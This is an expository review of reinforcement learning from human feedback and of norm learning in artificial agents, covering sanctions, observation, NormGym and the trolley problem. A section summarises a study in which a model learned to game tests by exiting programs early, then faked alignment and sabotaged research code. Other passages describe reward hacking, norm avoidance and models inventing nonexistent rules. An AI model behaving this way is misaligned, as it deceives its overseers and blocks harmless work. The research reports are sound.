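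A designer may not know which kind of feedback a trainer will give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, altered COACH to work with three kinds: the task's own reward, a 1 or 0 marking an action as correct or incorrect, and the advantage. They proved that their version, E-COACH, converges with all three, though possibly to a policy that is better only than similar ones. In a simulated grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three, while TAMER did badly with rewards because it looks only one step ahead.

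This robustness would not help the pacing dog, because E-COACH improves the discounted total of the feedback, and pacing has the larger total. The proof for correct-or-incorrect feedback avoids the problem by assuming that a learner who follows the target policy earns 1 at every step forever, but the dog's owner stops giving feedback at the door.

### Choosing between two answers

Instead of scoring each action, a person can compare two examples of behaviour. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing a video game or controlling a simulated robot. People chose the clip they preferred. The method assumes that a hidden reward *r* lies behind these choices, and that the chance of preferring clip A depends on the total in each clip:

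P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / [e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)]

R_A and R_B are the sums of *r* over the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose A 73% of the time. The program adjusts its estimate of *r* until the formula predicts people's choices as well as possible, then trains on that estimate by ordinary reinforcement learning. According to Zhang and colleagues, people may need to judge as little as 1% of what the agent does.

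The reward models that score a chatbot's answers during training learn in much the same way, from people's choices between two answers to the same request.

This method combines the two views. The program first treats each choice as a message, using it as evidence about what people want, and then treats the resulting estimate as a reward to maximise. Comparing clips has an advantage over praising single steps. Over eight steps, the dog's owner would give a total of 2 for pacing and 1.5 for going in. But if the owner compared clips of the two, they would surely choose the one where the dog went in, and the estimated rewards would have to change to fit that choice.

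The assumption that people compare clips by their total reward can still fail. Suppose neither of two clips shows the dog entering the house. One ends with the dog at the door, and the other ends with it at the far end of the garden. If only entering counts, both totals are zero and the formula predicts an even split. People would probably prefer the clip that ends at the door, because they think about what the dog could do next. The program can match that preference by giving a reward for being at the door, but a dog trained on this reward might wait there instead of going in.

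A language model's whole answer usually gets one score, so adding up scores across steps matters less. The method still assumes that one hidden score explains people's choices, and that only the difference between two scores affects them. It leaves out the rater's reasons. Someone might choose an answer because it is correct, because it sounds confident, or because the other one was rude, and the reward model has to infer the reason from many such choices.

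### What lasts after the teacher leaves

A reward-maximiser should stop doing what it was praised for when the praise stops, but a child may go on saying "please" for years. Ho and colleagues offer two explanations. A daughter whose father praises her for sharing might take the praise as a sign that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends. In their terms, she adopts his values. She might instead come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, and so adopt his rewards. If she made no friends, she might eventually stop sharing in the first case but not in the second. In both cases, the lack of praise once her father has left is not evidence against sharing.

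Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a program that adopts a teacher's rewards. A learner moved around a small grid with obstacles and lost 0.045 for each step forward. A simulated caregiver gave it 0.4 whenever it reached a green square, so a four-step walk there earned a net 0.22. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left. Walking to the square then brought only penalties, and an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped doing it.

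A second learner had also trained a neural network to predict the caregiver's reward for each state and action. Its total reward was

U = R_task + P × R_caregiver + (1 − P) × R_internal

where P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. R_task is the cost of moving, and R_internal is the network's prediction. When the caregiver left, the predicted rewards took over and the learner kept going to the square as often as before. It could even learn from them. After training with one obstacle, it practised on grids with five and did better than a copy whose learning the researchers had switched off. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of a learner that still had the caregiver.

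The same thing happened with helpful behaviour. In another version, the learner received a reward when a second character reached the square, but first it had to move a boulder out of the way. With the internal reward, the learner kept moving boulders after the caregiver had left.

But the prediction has to be accurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the learner reached fewer squares after the caregiver left, even as its internal reward rose. It had found loops that the network mistakenly rewarded. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designers did not intend.

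More data from the teachers in the 2019 experiments would not solve this problem. The simulated caregiver gave rewards only for the final result, but most people also praise the steps on the way. A dog that had learned to predict its owner's praise perfectly would keep pacing after the owner left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner recognise that if the caregiver praised the learner for lifting the boulder, the learner would take moving boulders as the goal, and would need some further inference to tell a means from an end. Internalising praise makes behaviour last, but the learner must first interpret the praise correctly.

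Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the reward model used to train a chatbot resembles the internal reward because it stands in for raters who are no longer present. Once training ends, the chatbot's policy no longer changes, so it will not unlearn good behavior as their first learner did. That risk applies to agents that keep learning from reward while people use them.

The message learner in the 2019 experiments needs no internal reward, because silence does not change its beliefs. However, its formula assumes that it will do whatever the teacher probably wants, even though an agent could work out exactly what people want and have no reason to do it.

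### Rewarding a model for cheating, with and without permission

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, bears on whether the meaning of a reward affects how a language model responds to it. The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. When they then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where cheating was possible, it learned to cheat. One available cheat was to make a program exit early in a way that the automatic tests counted as success.

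The model also began to behave badly in ways that had earned it no reward. In other tests, it cooperated with people who had harmful aims, pretended to share its developers' goals, and tried to sabotage research code. The researchers then repeated the training with an added instruction that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

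The tests rewarded the same exploit in both cases, so the size of the reward cannot explain the difference. An account based only on how much reward each action earned would correctly predict the same cheating in both cases, but it cannot explain why permission stopped the cheating from spreading to other behaviour. What the model learned from the reward depended on what the rewarded act meant in context. Without permission, the act broke the rules, while with permission, the model's instructions allowed it. To that extent, the study supports the message view.

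This result does not show that the model worked out what its trainers wanted. A simpler explanation is that people who cheat also tend to lie and do harm in the text from which language models first learn. Rewarding forbidden cheating may strengthen that whole pattern, while rewarding permitted cheating mostly strengthens following instructions. For this to happen, the model must associate kinds of behaviour with each other, but it need not reason about a teacher. In addition, the rewards came from automatic tests, and the message came from the instruction.

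The cheating result favours the reward view, because the model cheated with or without permission. A learner that used its score as evidence of what the programmers wanted should have suspected that they wanted working code and that the tests were faulty. A more direct test of the message view would keep the instructions about cheating the same and change only what the model is told about the score. One copy could be told that the score reflects the developers' considered judgement, and another that it comes from an unreliable test. If the model treats reward as a message, the second copy should learn less from the score.

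## Learning norms from sanctions and from watching others

People follow many norms that nobody has ever punished them for breaking. They may have learned these norms by seeing someone else told off, or by noticing that nobody in the room does a certain thing. When a learner is scolded, the scolding can act as a negative reward or as a message about what the teacher wants. But a learner that adjusts only to its own rewards learns nothing from watching someone else be scolded, because its own reward doesn't change.

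### Watching other people get punished

In an experiment published in 1965, the psychologist Albert Bandura tested what children learn by watching. He showed 66 nursery-school children a short film of a man punching and kicking a large inflatable doll, hitting it with a mallet and throwing balls at it. For one group, the film ended there. A second group also saw another adult praise the man and give him sweets and soft drinks, and a third saw an adult scold him and spank him with a rolled-up magazine.

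Each child then spent ten minutes in a room with the same kind of doll. Children who had seen the man punished copied fewer of his acts than the others. Bandura then offered all the children juice and stickers for each act they could reproduce, and the difference between the groups disappeared. The children who had seen the punishment had learned the acts as well as the others but had held back from performing them.

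Thorndike had doubted that an animal could learn anything by watching another act. The children in Bandura's experiment learned from a film without acting or being rewarded, so the law of effect cannot explain what they learned. The experiment doesn't show how they understood the punishment. They may have expected to be spanked themselves, or they may have concluded that hitting the doll was wrong. Offering the children juice for hitting the doll doesn't settle the question, because the offer also gave them permission to hit it.

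People can learn a rule by watching someone else break it, without making the mistake themselves. Suppose eight people join a workplace with ten unwritten rules, and one reprimand is enough to teach a rule to anyone who receives or sees it. They need 80 reprimands in total if each person learns only from their own, but only ten if everyone sees every reprimand. Learning by watching matters most when a single mistake could be fatal.

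Observers have to do more than learners who are punished themselves. They have to recognise the other person's act as something they could do, and judge how bad the outcome was. Q-learning can use records of other agents' behaviour, but those records must include the rewards, and a bystander who sees a scolding can't see how much it hurt.

### Prediction errors about what a group does

Recent studies have fitted learning models to the way people pick up norms. *How do children adapt their fairness norm?* reports a task in which children accepted or rejected another player's offers to divide some tokens. As the task went on, they became less likely to reject the same medium-sized offer. A Rescorla–Wagner rule explained this better than a fixed idea of fairness did:

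N ← N + ε(offer − N)

N is the offer the child regards as normal, ε (epsilon) is the learning rate, and the bracket is a *norm prediction error*. The child starts by expecting an equal split, so with 20 tokens N starts at 10. If ε is 0.2, three offers of 4 lower N to 8.8, then 7.8, then 7.1. The child now regards an offer of 7 as normal, though it would have seemed stingy at the start.

In *Learning how to behave*, Hertz (2021) had people play a game with computer-controlled players that followed a norm. Participants at first complied with whatever norm these players showed. They adapted when the norm changed, except that a norm of actively harming others was hard to shift. In the learning models Hertz fitted, people learned faster from what others did than from what they failed to do. They also attributed harmful behaviour to the whole group more quickly than helpful behaviour.

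Such models learn what people usually do, which is only part of a norm. On a road where most drivers exceed the speed limit, a learner that tracks averages will predict speeding, but not whether other drivers would object to it. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests a simple way that expectations could lead to disapproval. Unfamiliar behaviour causes a prediction error, which tends to be unpleasant, so the observer becomes less friendly towards whoever caused it. This may explain some of children's early enforcement of norms. It fits less well when the surprise is welcome, as with an unusually generous gift.

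People also learn from others how to punish. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) asked 314 Canadians how they would react to 17 minor violations, such as swearing at a daycare centre. At first, they chose to do nothing 73% of the time, to gossip 12%, to confront the person 10% and to avoid the person 5%. The participants then guessed how other people would react to 22 new violations and saw each person's answer. The researchers had selected the answers so that 15 of the 22 used the same kind of punishment.

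When the participants judged the original 17 violations again, they were more likely than before to choose the punishment they had seen. They had seen it applied only to other violations, so they had apparently learned a general pattern. However, they only said what they would do, and 293 of the 314 participants were women. A prediction-error model would also suit a task in which people guess and then see the answer, but the researchers did not fit one.

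### An agent that learns what its group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn from sanctions between other agents. Each agent can fire a beam at any agent within range. One hit freezes the target for 25 steps. If a second hit follows soon afterwards, the target loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps.

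Whenever one agent has another in range, firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval. All the agents receive a record of every decision and what the deciding agent saw just before it. They don't see one another's rewards or policies. The researchers compare the record to a shared database of every time one driver honked at another.

Each agent uses this record to train its own classifier, a neural network that looks at a single image and outputs *p*, the probability that the group would punish the agent in view. Training minimises the average of

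−[*z* log *p* + (1 − *z*) log(1 − *p*)]

where *z* is 1 if the deciding agent fired and 0 if it did not. If the classifier predicts 0.9, this penalty is about 0.1 when the agent fired and 2.3 when it did not.

The agent then receives an intrinsic reward for punishing as the group does:

- +α if it fires and *p* is at least 0.5
- −β if it fires and *p* is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not fire

In one of the two games, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4, while eating a berry earned a reward of 1 or 2. The agent adds this intrinsic reward to its task reward and trains on the total with an actor–critic method. Its policy also takes as input the classifier's output for the agent in view.

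In this design, agents learn to enforce a norm by watching others, and the classifier affects only when they punish. The intrinsic reward does not discourage an agent from doing what the classifier predicts the group would punish. Agents learn to obey the norm because they lose time and points when they are hit as punishment.

In the first game, 16 agents shared a field with 384 places for red, green or blue berries. Agents could replant berries in another colour, but this took time they could have spent eating. Half the agents got 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half got 2 for green and 1 for any other. Berries of each colour grew faster when that colour filled more of the field. An agent took on the colour it had last planted and usually turned grey again once it ate, so others could recognise agents that ate without planting.

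A field of one colour grows berries three times as fast as a field split equally between three. Averaged across all agents, a red or green berry is worth 1.5 points, a blue one is worth 1, and the average berry in the mixed field is worth 1.33. In the time the mixed field yields 1.33 points, an all-red or all-green field yields 4.5 and an all-blue one yields 3, ignoring what agents lose by planting and punishing. Agreeing on blue is therefore much better than not agreeing, even though no agent prefers blue.

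In the second game, agents ate apples that grew only if someone cleaned up pollution. There were two kinds of pollution, and cleaning both equally was no better than cleaning neither, so the group had to agree on which one to clean.

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the first game 20 times and the second ten times. In the berry game, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average. In both games, the agents earned more total reward as a group than ordinary learners did, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They punished each other about as often as ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the other, so the gain came from punishing different behaviour.

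The process amplifies accidents. If agents happen to fire slightly more often at those who plant red early on, the classifiers learn this pattern and reward more of the same firing. Some groups settled on blue for this reason. The researchers note that human norms can be arbitrary or harmful in the same way, and that their method might produce only harmful norms in some games.

In the apple game, the researchers also tested agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves. These agents did better than ordinary learners but worse than those with the public record. When the classifier kept learning throughout, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell back, so in the main experiments the researchers froze it after 50 to 100 million steps. They suspect that once a group stops doing something, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops classifying it as something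 the group punishes. Freezing prevents this, but a frozen classifier can't adapt when a norm changes. The classifier also works from a single image, so it can recognise a violation only if the violator looks different afterwards.

Another weakness is that the method treats every decision not to fire as approval. This works in a game where firing is easy and the record is complete. But people in the Canadian study chose to do nothing about 73% of the violations, so the same method would count most of them as approved.

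### A pointless rule that helps with a useful one

Many norms have no obvious purpose, such as rules about which hand gestures are rude or how to wear one's hair. Researchers call these *silly rules*. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that adding a silly rule to a simulated society could help its members learn a rule that mattered.

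Eight agents at a time looked for berries, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps after an agent ate it. From then on, each berry that agent ate was worth only 1 point. The delay makes credit assignment hard, as with Thorndike's delayed door.

The agents could also fire a punishing beam, in which case the agent firing it lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that broke the taboo changed colour, which other agents could see but it could not. Any agent that punished it gained 15 points instead of losing 20, though the group still lost 20 points overall from each punishment.

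Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with a second taboo on a harmless berry. Only groups with a taboo learned to avoid the poison, because punishment came much sooner than the poison's effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), describes the results in detail.

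Groups with the extra taboo spent less time poisoned than groups with only the useful one. Later in training, they also ate fewer taboo berries in total, although twice as many kinds were taboo.

The order in which agents learned helps explain this. They first stopped punishing those who had done nothing wrong, then got better at catching those who had, and only then began to avoid taboo berries. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skills whichever berry it has eaten, whereas agents have to learn each taboo separately. A second taboo gives agents more offenders to practise on, and once they punish reliably, eating either berry soon has consequences.

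Differences between groups support this explanation. Among the 15 groups with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early in training spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). In groups with both taboos, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.50) and just short of statistical significance. The researchers also tested single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents from groups with both taboos learned sooner to punish the marked agent and to avoid the poisonous berry.

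The benefit to the group as a whole was temporary. Groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in only three of the ten training periods, all in the middle of training. Two of these differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Agents lose points when they enforce a useless rule, and they forgo points when they avoid a harmless berry.

The experiment shows that a silly rule can help, but not that human societies have silly rules for this reason. The researchers decided what was taboo, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the agents did not have to develop a norm or agree on one. The agents learned to comply only by being punished themselves. A designer who wanted agents to practise enforcement could presumably arrange it without a silly rule, for example by staging extra violations in a simulator.

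### Fear and approval at second hand

Bandura divided learning by observation into attention, retention, reproduction and a final step that determines whether the observer uses what it has learned. *Intrinsic Vicarious Conditioning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) turns a version of these steps into an intrinsic reward. The paper cites research in which children learned to fear something by watching a parent's reaction, without getting a shock themselves, but did not learn the fear from a stranger.

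Their agent first receives a few short recordings of another agent's experience, each with a value *v* that is positive or negative. A neural network converts each recording into a list of numbers and stores it in memory. While the agent is learning its task, the same network converts the agent's own last few observations and estimates the probability *p* that they match the stored behaviour. The intrinsic reward is

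*i* = *vp* if *p* is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The threshold prevents weak resemblances from affecting behaviour. The agent doesn't need to know which actions the demonstrator took or what rewards it received.

The researchers tested this in two simulations in which a fatal mistake ended the run without any penalty, so the agent got no direct signal that it had done something wrong. In the first, the agent walked along a pavement beside a road. With 26 recordings of dangerous behaviour and a threshold of 0.6, it lasted 142 steps on average, compared with 117 under ordinary PPO. Under an earlier method without a threshold, it lasted only 44, because it was penalised nearly all the time and did best by ending the run quickly.

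In the second simulation, which involved driving a racing car, recordings of driving in the middle of the track increased the average run from 33 steps to 88. However, the reward for covering the track fell from 4.66 to 1.36 because the agent drove more cautiously. Recordings of driving off the track shortened runs to between 18 and 25 steps.

Each average comes from five training runs, and longer runs don't necessarily mean that the agent is completing its task. The agent on the pavement almost never reached its goal. The method also cannot remove a stored fear that turns out to be wrong.

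A more basic limit for learning norms is that the recordings contain what the demonstrator itself observed. A bystander who sees a scolding from across the room has to work out what the situation looked like to the person being scolded, a step the method skips. The bystander also has to judge from people's reactions whether the behavior was acceptable, but here the researchers supply that judgment.

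### Fifty hidden norms

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current AI systems can learn a norm as newcomers to a group. It uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms so that a language model cannot recall the right one from its training text.

The newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a library, with five to nine other agents. It has to reach a target, such as the counter or a seat, and then leave. Everyone is subject to the same hidden norm, which belongs to one of four families:

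| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must form a zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Each of three groups must use its own door |

An agent can still break the norm, but a red X then appears on the agent for one step, visible to everyone. An agent gains 10 points for reaching each of the two goals and loses 20 for a violation, 5 for a collision and 0.1 for each step.

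The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At least one of the other agents ignores it, so there are violations to observe. After each step, a language model records its current guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. It then uses its final answer in six test episodes, three in the same café and three in a different place. Li and colleagues designed the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. *Joint success* means completing both goals without any violations.

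To check that the tasks were solvable, the researchers also recruited 50 people, each of whom tried two of 25 randomly chosen norms. They counted only the best result for each norm, so the human result reflects good performance rather than average performance.

| Newcomer | Joint success, same café | Joint success, new place | Task success, same café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
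| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Best of four smaller models | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| People, best result per norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |

Task success gives half credit for reaching one of the two goals. The last row shows that the main difficulty was finding out the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled once it knew the norm. The models mostly applied what they did learn to a new place. Claude Opus 5 did best on access norms (69.4%) and worst on allocation norms (30.3%), which were also the hardest for people (67%).

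The models' answers improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers for accuracy, and human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of its scores.

The model's answers improved most after its own violations, less after someone else's, and almost not at all after it saw others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly answered that agents had to stay more than six squares from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without a sanction, but the model changed its answer only after it was sanctioned itself. Most of the people, by contrast, said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

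Some of this gap may come from how the models received the evidence. The written record of the last ten steps showed whether a model had itself been sanctioned. According to the appendix, sanctions on others appeared as marks in the current image, and the written record does not seem to have listed them. There were also about three contrary moves per step, so a model with a ten-step memory would have had access to only about 30 of the 173 contrary moves at once. Presenting both kinds of sanction in the same way would show how much of the gap is due to the models themselves.

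The models also inferred rules that did not exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final answers, 43% had no basis in the real norm, such as rules against entering certain areas, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. An agent that follows extra rules may avoid sanctions, but it will also be slow or refuse to do harmless things.

Li and colleagues tested whether the models were only copying others by taking eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the real norm. On one of the other two, it inferred a queueing rule from the pauses and missed the forbidden door.

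### When penalties stop an agent from acting

Li and colleagues also trained conventional reinforcement learning agents, using Q-learning with a neural network. They trained a separate agent for each norm over a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. They tried a simple network and a convolutional one, which is better suited to maps and images, and trained each with and without penalties. These are the results in the familiar café:

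| Network | Penalties in training | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Simple | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Penalties almost stopped the agents from doing their task and barely improved compliance. Out of 150 test episodes, the simple network had joint success in 12 with penalties and 10 without. The condition without penalties removed both the collision penalty and the norm penalty, so the comparison can't show how much of the damage came from the norm penalty alone.

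The agents trained with penalties waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. The norm about even-numbered turns shows why agents can learn to wait. An agent that ignores this norm and walks 20 steps breaks it ten times and loses 200 points, far more than the 20 it earns for its goals. An agent that waits for 100 steps loses only 10. Obeying the norm by moving on every second turn would earn the most, 20 − 4 = 16 points. But an agent that has learned to stand still rarely gets far enough to discover this, much as Solomon's dogs never found out that the shock was off.

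These agents could see the marks on others, but sanctions on others did not affect their own rewards. Adding rewards for moving closer to the goal raised task success to 39.0% and 54.7%, while joint success changed to 8.7% and 7.3%. The extra rewards helped the agents move toward the goal but gave no information about the norm.

### What fine-tuning changed

Li and colleagues then tried to train a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to learn norms better. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing. They trained a separate version of the model for each family. In one exercise, the model picked the hidden norm from a list. In another, it chose a move that complied with the norm, and in a third, it judged whether another agent's move would break it. A fourth version of the training combined the last two exercises.

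| Training | Joint success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Picking the norm | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing moves | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging others' moves | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Choosing and judging | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The model got much better at the exercises, even with norms it had not trained on. For example, its accuracy at judging others' moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, where guessing would give 50%. Little of this improvement carried over to the full task. The best result was seven successes in 51 episodes (13.7%), with three episodes for each of 17 norms, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

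Judging others helped only when combined with choosing moves. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents also needed both rewards for their own behaviour and a classifier for other agents' behaviour. But after every kind of training, seeing others comply or receive sanctions hardly changed the small model's estimate of the norm. Larger models might gain more from such training. Norms are also easier to learn in NormGym than in most real groups, because they never change and every violation gets an immediate, visible sanction.

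## Where a norm belongs in a learning agent: reward, rule or prediction

The agents in NormGym had to find out what the norm was. A designer who already knows the norm still has to decide where in the agent to put it. For example, a delivery robot might fetch parcels from a counter where people queue. Its designer could subtract reward whenever the robot pushes in, write a rule that a separate program checks, or rely on a model that predicts what a courier would do there.

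### The price of pushing in

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 for each delivery and loses 0.5 for each minute it waits. If the queue takes six minutes, queueing is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and pushing in is worth 10. A penalty of 5 for pushing in lowers its value to 5, so the robot queues.

However, the robot will still push in whenever the penalty for waiting would exceed 5, as it would in any queue longer than ten minutes. It therefore follows the norm in short queues and breaks it in long ones, where people have waited longest and would probably mind most. If the designer doubles the penalty for waiting to speed up deliveries, the limit falls to five minutes and the robot starts pushing into the six-minute queue too.

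A very large penalty causes a different problem, because queues aren't always easy to recognise. Suppose the robot joins in the wrong place 5% of the time when it tries to queue, and gets the penalty anyway. With a penalty of 140, queueing is worth 7 − 0.05 × 140 = 0. With a higher penalty, the robot does best to stay at its charging point, much as the NormGym agents trained with penalties spent most of their time waiting.

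Sometimes no single penalty works for every delivery. An express parcel might earn 300 but lose 200 of that if the robot waits six minutes. The robot will queue with that parcel only if the penalty for pushing in is above about 211, but a penalty that high stops it from fetching ordinary parcels at all. Limiting the average number of violations would prevent larger payments from increasing the total number of violations, but the robot would still push in for the parcels that paid best.

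Treating a norm as a penalty that other rewards can outweigh isn't always wrong. People in a queue would probably let a robot through if it was carrying a defibrillator to a patient. But if saving six minutes earns a reward of 200 in both cases, the robot's reward is the same for the defibrillator as for the express parcel. The reward leaves out the reason for the hurry, which is what the people in the queue care about.

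### A rule that a separate program checks

In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) keep the norm outside the learner. They write norms in general terms, such as "a buyer must pick up the goods before paying". A designer then links each term to something concrete, such as "buyer" to a robot called Robby and "goods" to a pack of batteries. A program compares each norm with the record of what the robot has done and marks it as fulfilled, violated or neither. The queue norm could take the same form, as "a customer must join the end of the queue before collecting a parcel".

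People can read such a rule and check the robot's record against it, even if they can't interpret its neural network. The robot still learns from reward, which depends on the checking program. In the simplest version, the robot received a reward of 1 once it had fulfilled every norm and lost 0.0001 on each step. In a simulated store with 13 items for sale, it rarely found this reward by chance, and only one of ten training runs succeeded.

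The researchers then gave the robot part of the reward each time it fulfilled a norm. Because it might learn to break one norm and still collect the reward for the others, they stopped all further reward after any violation. With this change the robot made steady progress, even though it now also had to leave by the door after paying. Some runs still hadn't reached a near-optimal policy after 4 million steps.

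Stopping the reward would also help with the queue. If pushing in cancels the whole reward for a delivery, it is worth 0 whatever the parcel. Queueing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5 with the ordinary parcel and 0.95 × 300 − 200 = 85 with the express one, so the robot queues with both. But pushing in may pay off again if the robot can give up the reward for a low-value delivery to start a high-value one sooner. A robot that joins in the wrong place by mistake also has no reason to go back and join the end. Tomic and colleagues did not test such trade-offs, because following the norms was the robot's whole task.

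Writing norms in general terms also let the researchers leave out most information about objects that the norms did not mention, which cut the robot's input from 162 numbers to 39. Almost every run then succeeded in the store with 13 items. The robot could also buy a drill instead of batteries without further training. A second robot used the same policy in a factory, where "getting the goods" meant lifting a box from a conveyor belt and "paying" meant leaving it at a hatch. It usually succeeded, whereas a robot trained from scratch in the factory learned almost nothing in 4 million steps.

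### Conflicting and unwritten norms

The system handles one set of norms at a time. A real customer must also avoid bumping into people or making too much noise, and Tomic and colleagues leave open how to combine norms from different sources. The checking program also checks only norms that someone has written down, so it would pass a robot that joined the end of the queue but stood a centimetre behind the last person.

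The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) mainly addresses exceptions and conflicts. Pinocchio stands for an agent that will do anything for reward, and Jiminy Cricket for the adviser who tells it what is right. In the proposed system, advisers represent several parties, such as the user, the police and the manufacturer. They use arguments, which can defeat one another, to decide whether a norm applies in a given situation.

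In the queue example, the argument that the robot is carrying a defibrillator would defeat the norm against pushing in. The news that the patient has already recovered would defeat that argument, so the norm would apply again. This method takes account of the reason for the hurry, which the reward left out. Jiminy, an earlier system that the thesis builds on, also uses the parties' arguments and preferences to settle dilemmas in which every available action breaks some norm.

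The advisers' verdict still has to influence what the robot learns. AJAR, another of the earlier systems, turns the verdict into a number and combines it with the task reward, so a large enough reward can again outweigh a violation. Norm-guided reinforcement learning gives compliance priority over reward. If applied strictly, this priority has the same effect as an infinite penalty. Queueing carries a 5% risk of a violation and staying at the charging point carries none, so the robot would never leave. A designer could avoid this by treating options with nearly equal risk as tied and letting the reward decide between them.

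Listing every exception by hand is hard, so the thesis includes an algorithm that extracts the reasons behind the advisers' decisions. The algorithm can find the rule only if someone can already judge individual cases.

Exceptions also create loopholes. Alcaraz describes *norm avoidance*, in which an agent exploits its norms much as a reward-hacking agent exploits its reward. If robots carrying medical supplies may go to the front, the delivery robot could learn to carry a box of plasters on every trip. The thesis proposes ways to reduce the problem, but any written exception depends on a condition that the agent may be able to bring about itself.

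### Aversion to an act and concern for its result

People also don't seem to judge actions by adding everything up as reward. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think it is right to flip a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but only a small minority think it is right to push someone in front of the trolley to stop it. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, so someone who only counted lives would judge them alike.

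Psychologists had often explained responses to the trolley problem as a conflict between emotion and reasoning. Cushman (2013) objects that each judgement requires both. People who want to save the five must care about them, and people who refuse to push must work out what kind of act pushing is. He treats the aversion to pushing as a model-free value stored for the act itself, and concern for the five as model-based, meaning that it depends on the expected results. Pushing people has usually led to distress or punishment, so it has a low stored value, while flipping switches has no such history. This account may also explain why people think it worse to give someone poison than to withhold the antidote, since a stored action value affects judgement only when there is an action.

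If the act has a value of its own, people should dislike performing it even when they know it will do no harm. *Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 108 people. One group performed five pretend attacks, such as firing a replica gun in a man's face, drawing a rubber knife across his throat and smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things. A third performed similar movements that were not pretend attacks, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with the rubber knife. The researchers measured how much the participants' blood vessels tightened, which is a sign of negative stress. The table gives the average change from rest.

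| Group | While thinking about the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend attacks | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend attacks | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless movements | 29 | −28 |

The difference appeared while people were still thinking about the first act. Those about to attack averaged 90, compared with 31 for those about to watch and 30 for those about to make a harmless movement.

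The pretend attacks might have made people imagine real injuries. The researchers reply that watching should then have been as stressful as performing, which is reasonable, but performers may have had other worries. The first attack was a hammer blow to a shin protected by a plastic pipe, and the person holding the hammer would have been responsible for an accident. That worry can't easily explain the reaction to the doll, and the researchers found no significant difference between earlier and later acts. Faulty equipment and other problems also excluded 33 people from the physical measurements, and watchers reported feeling as bad afterwards as performers. The evidence for a separate aversion to the act is therefore fairly good but not conclusive.

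Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) tried to separate the two kinds of aversion. According to Cushman, they asked people how upset they would be by things such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife or seeing a footballer break a leg. Discomfort with harmless but violent-looking acts strongly predicted who would reject sacrificing one person to save several, even when people answered the questionnaires two years apart. Discomfort with injuries predicted it weakly or not at all.

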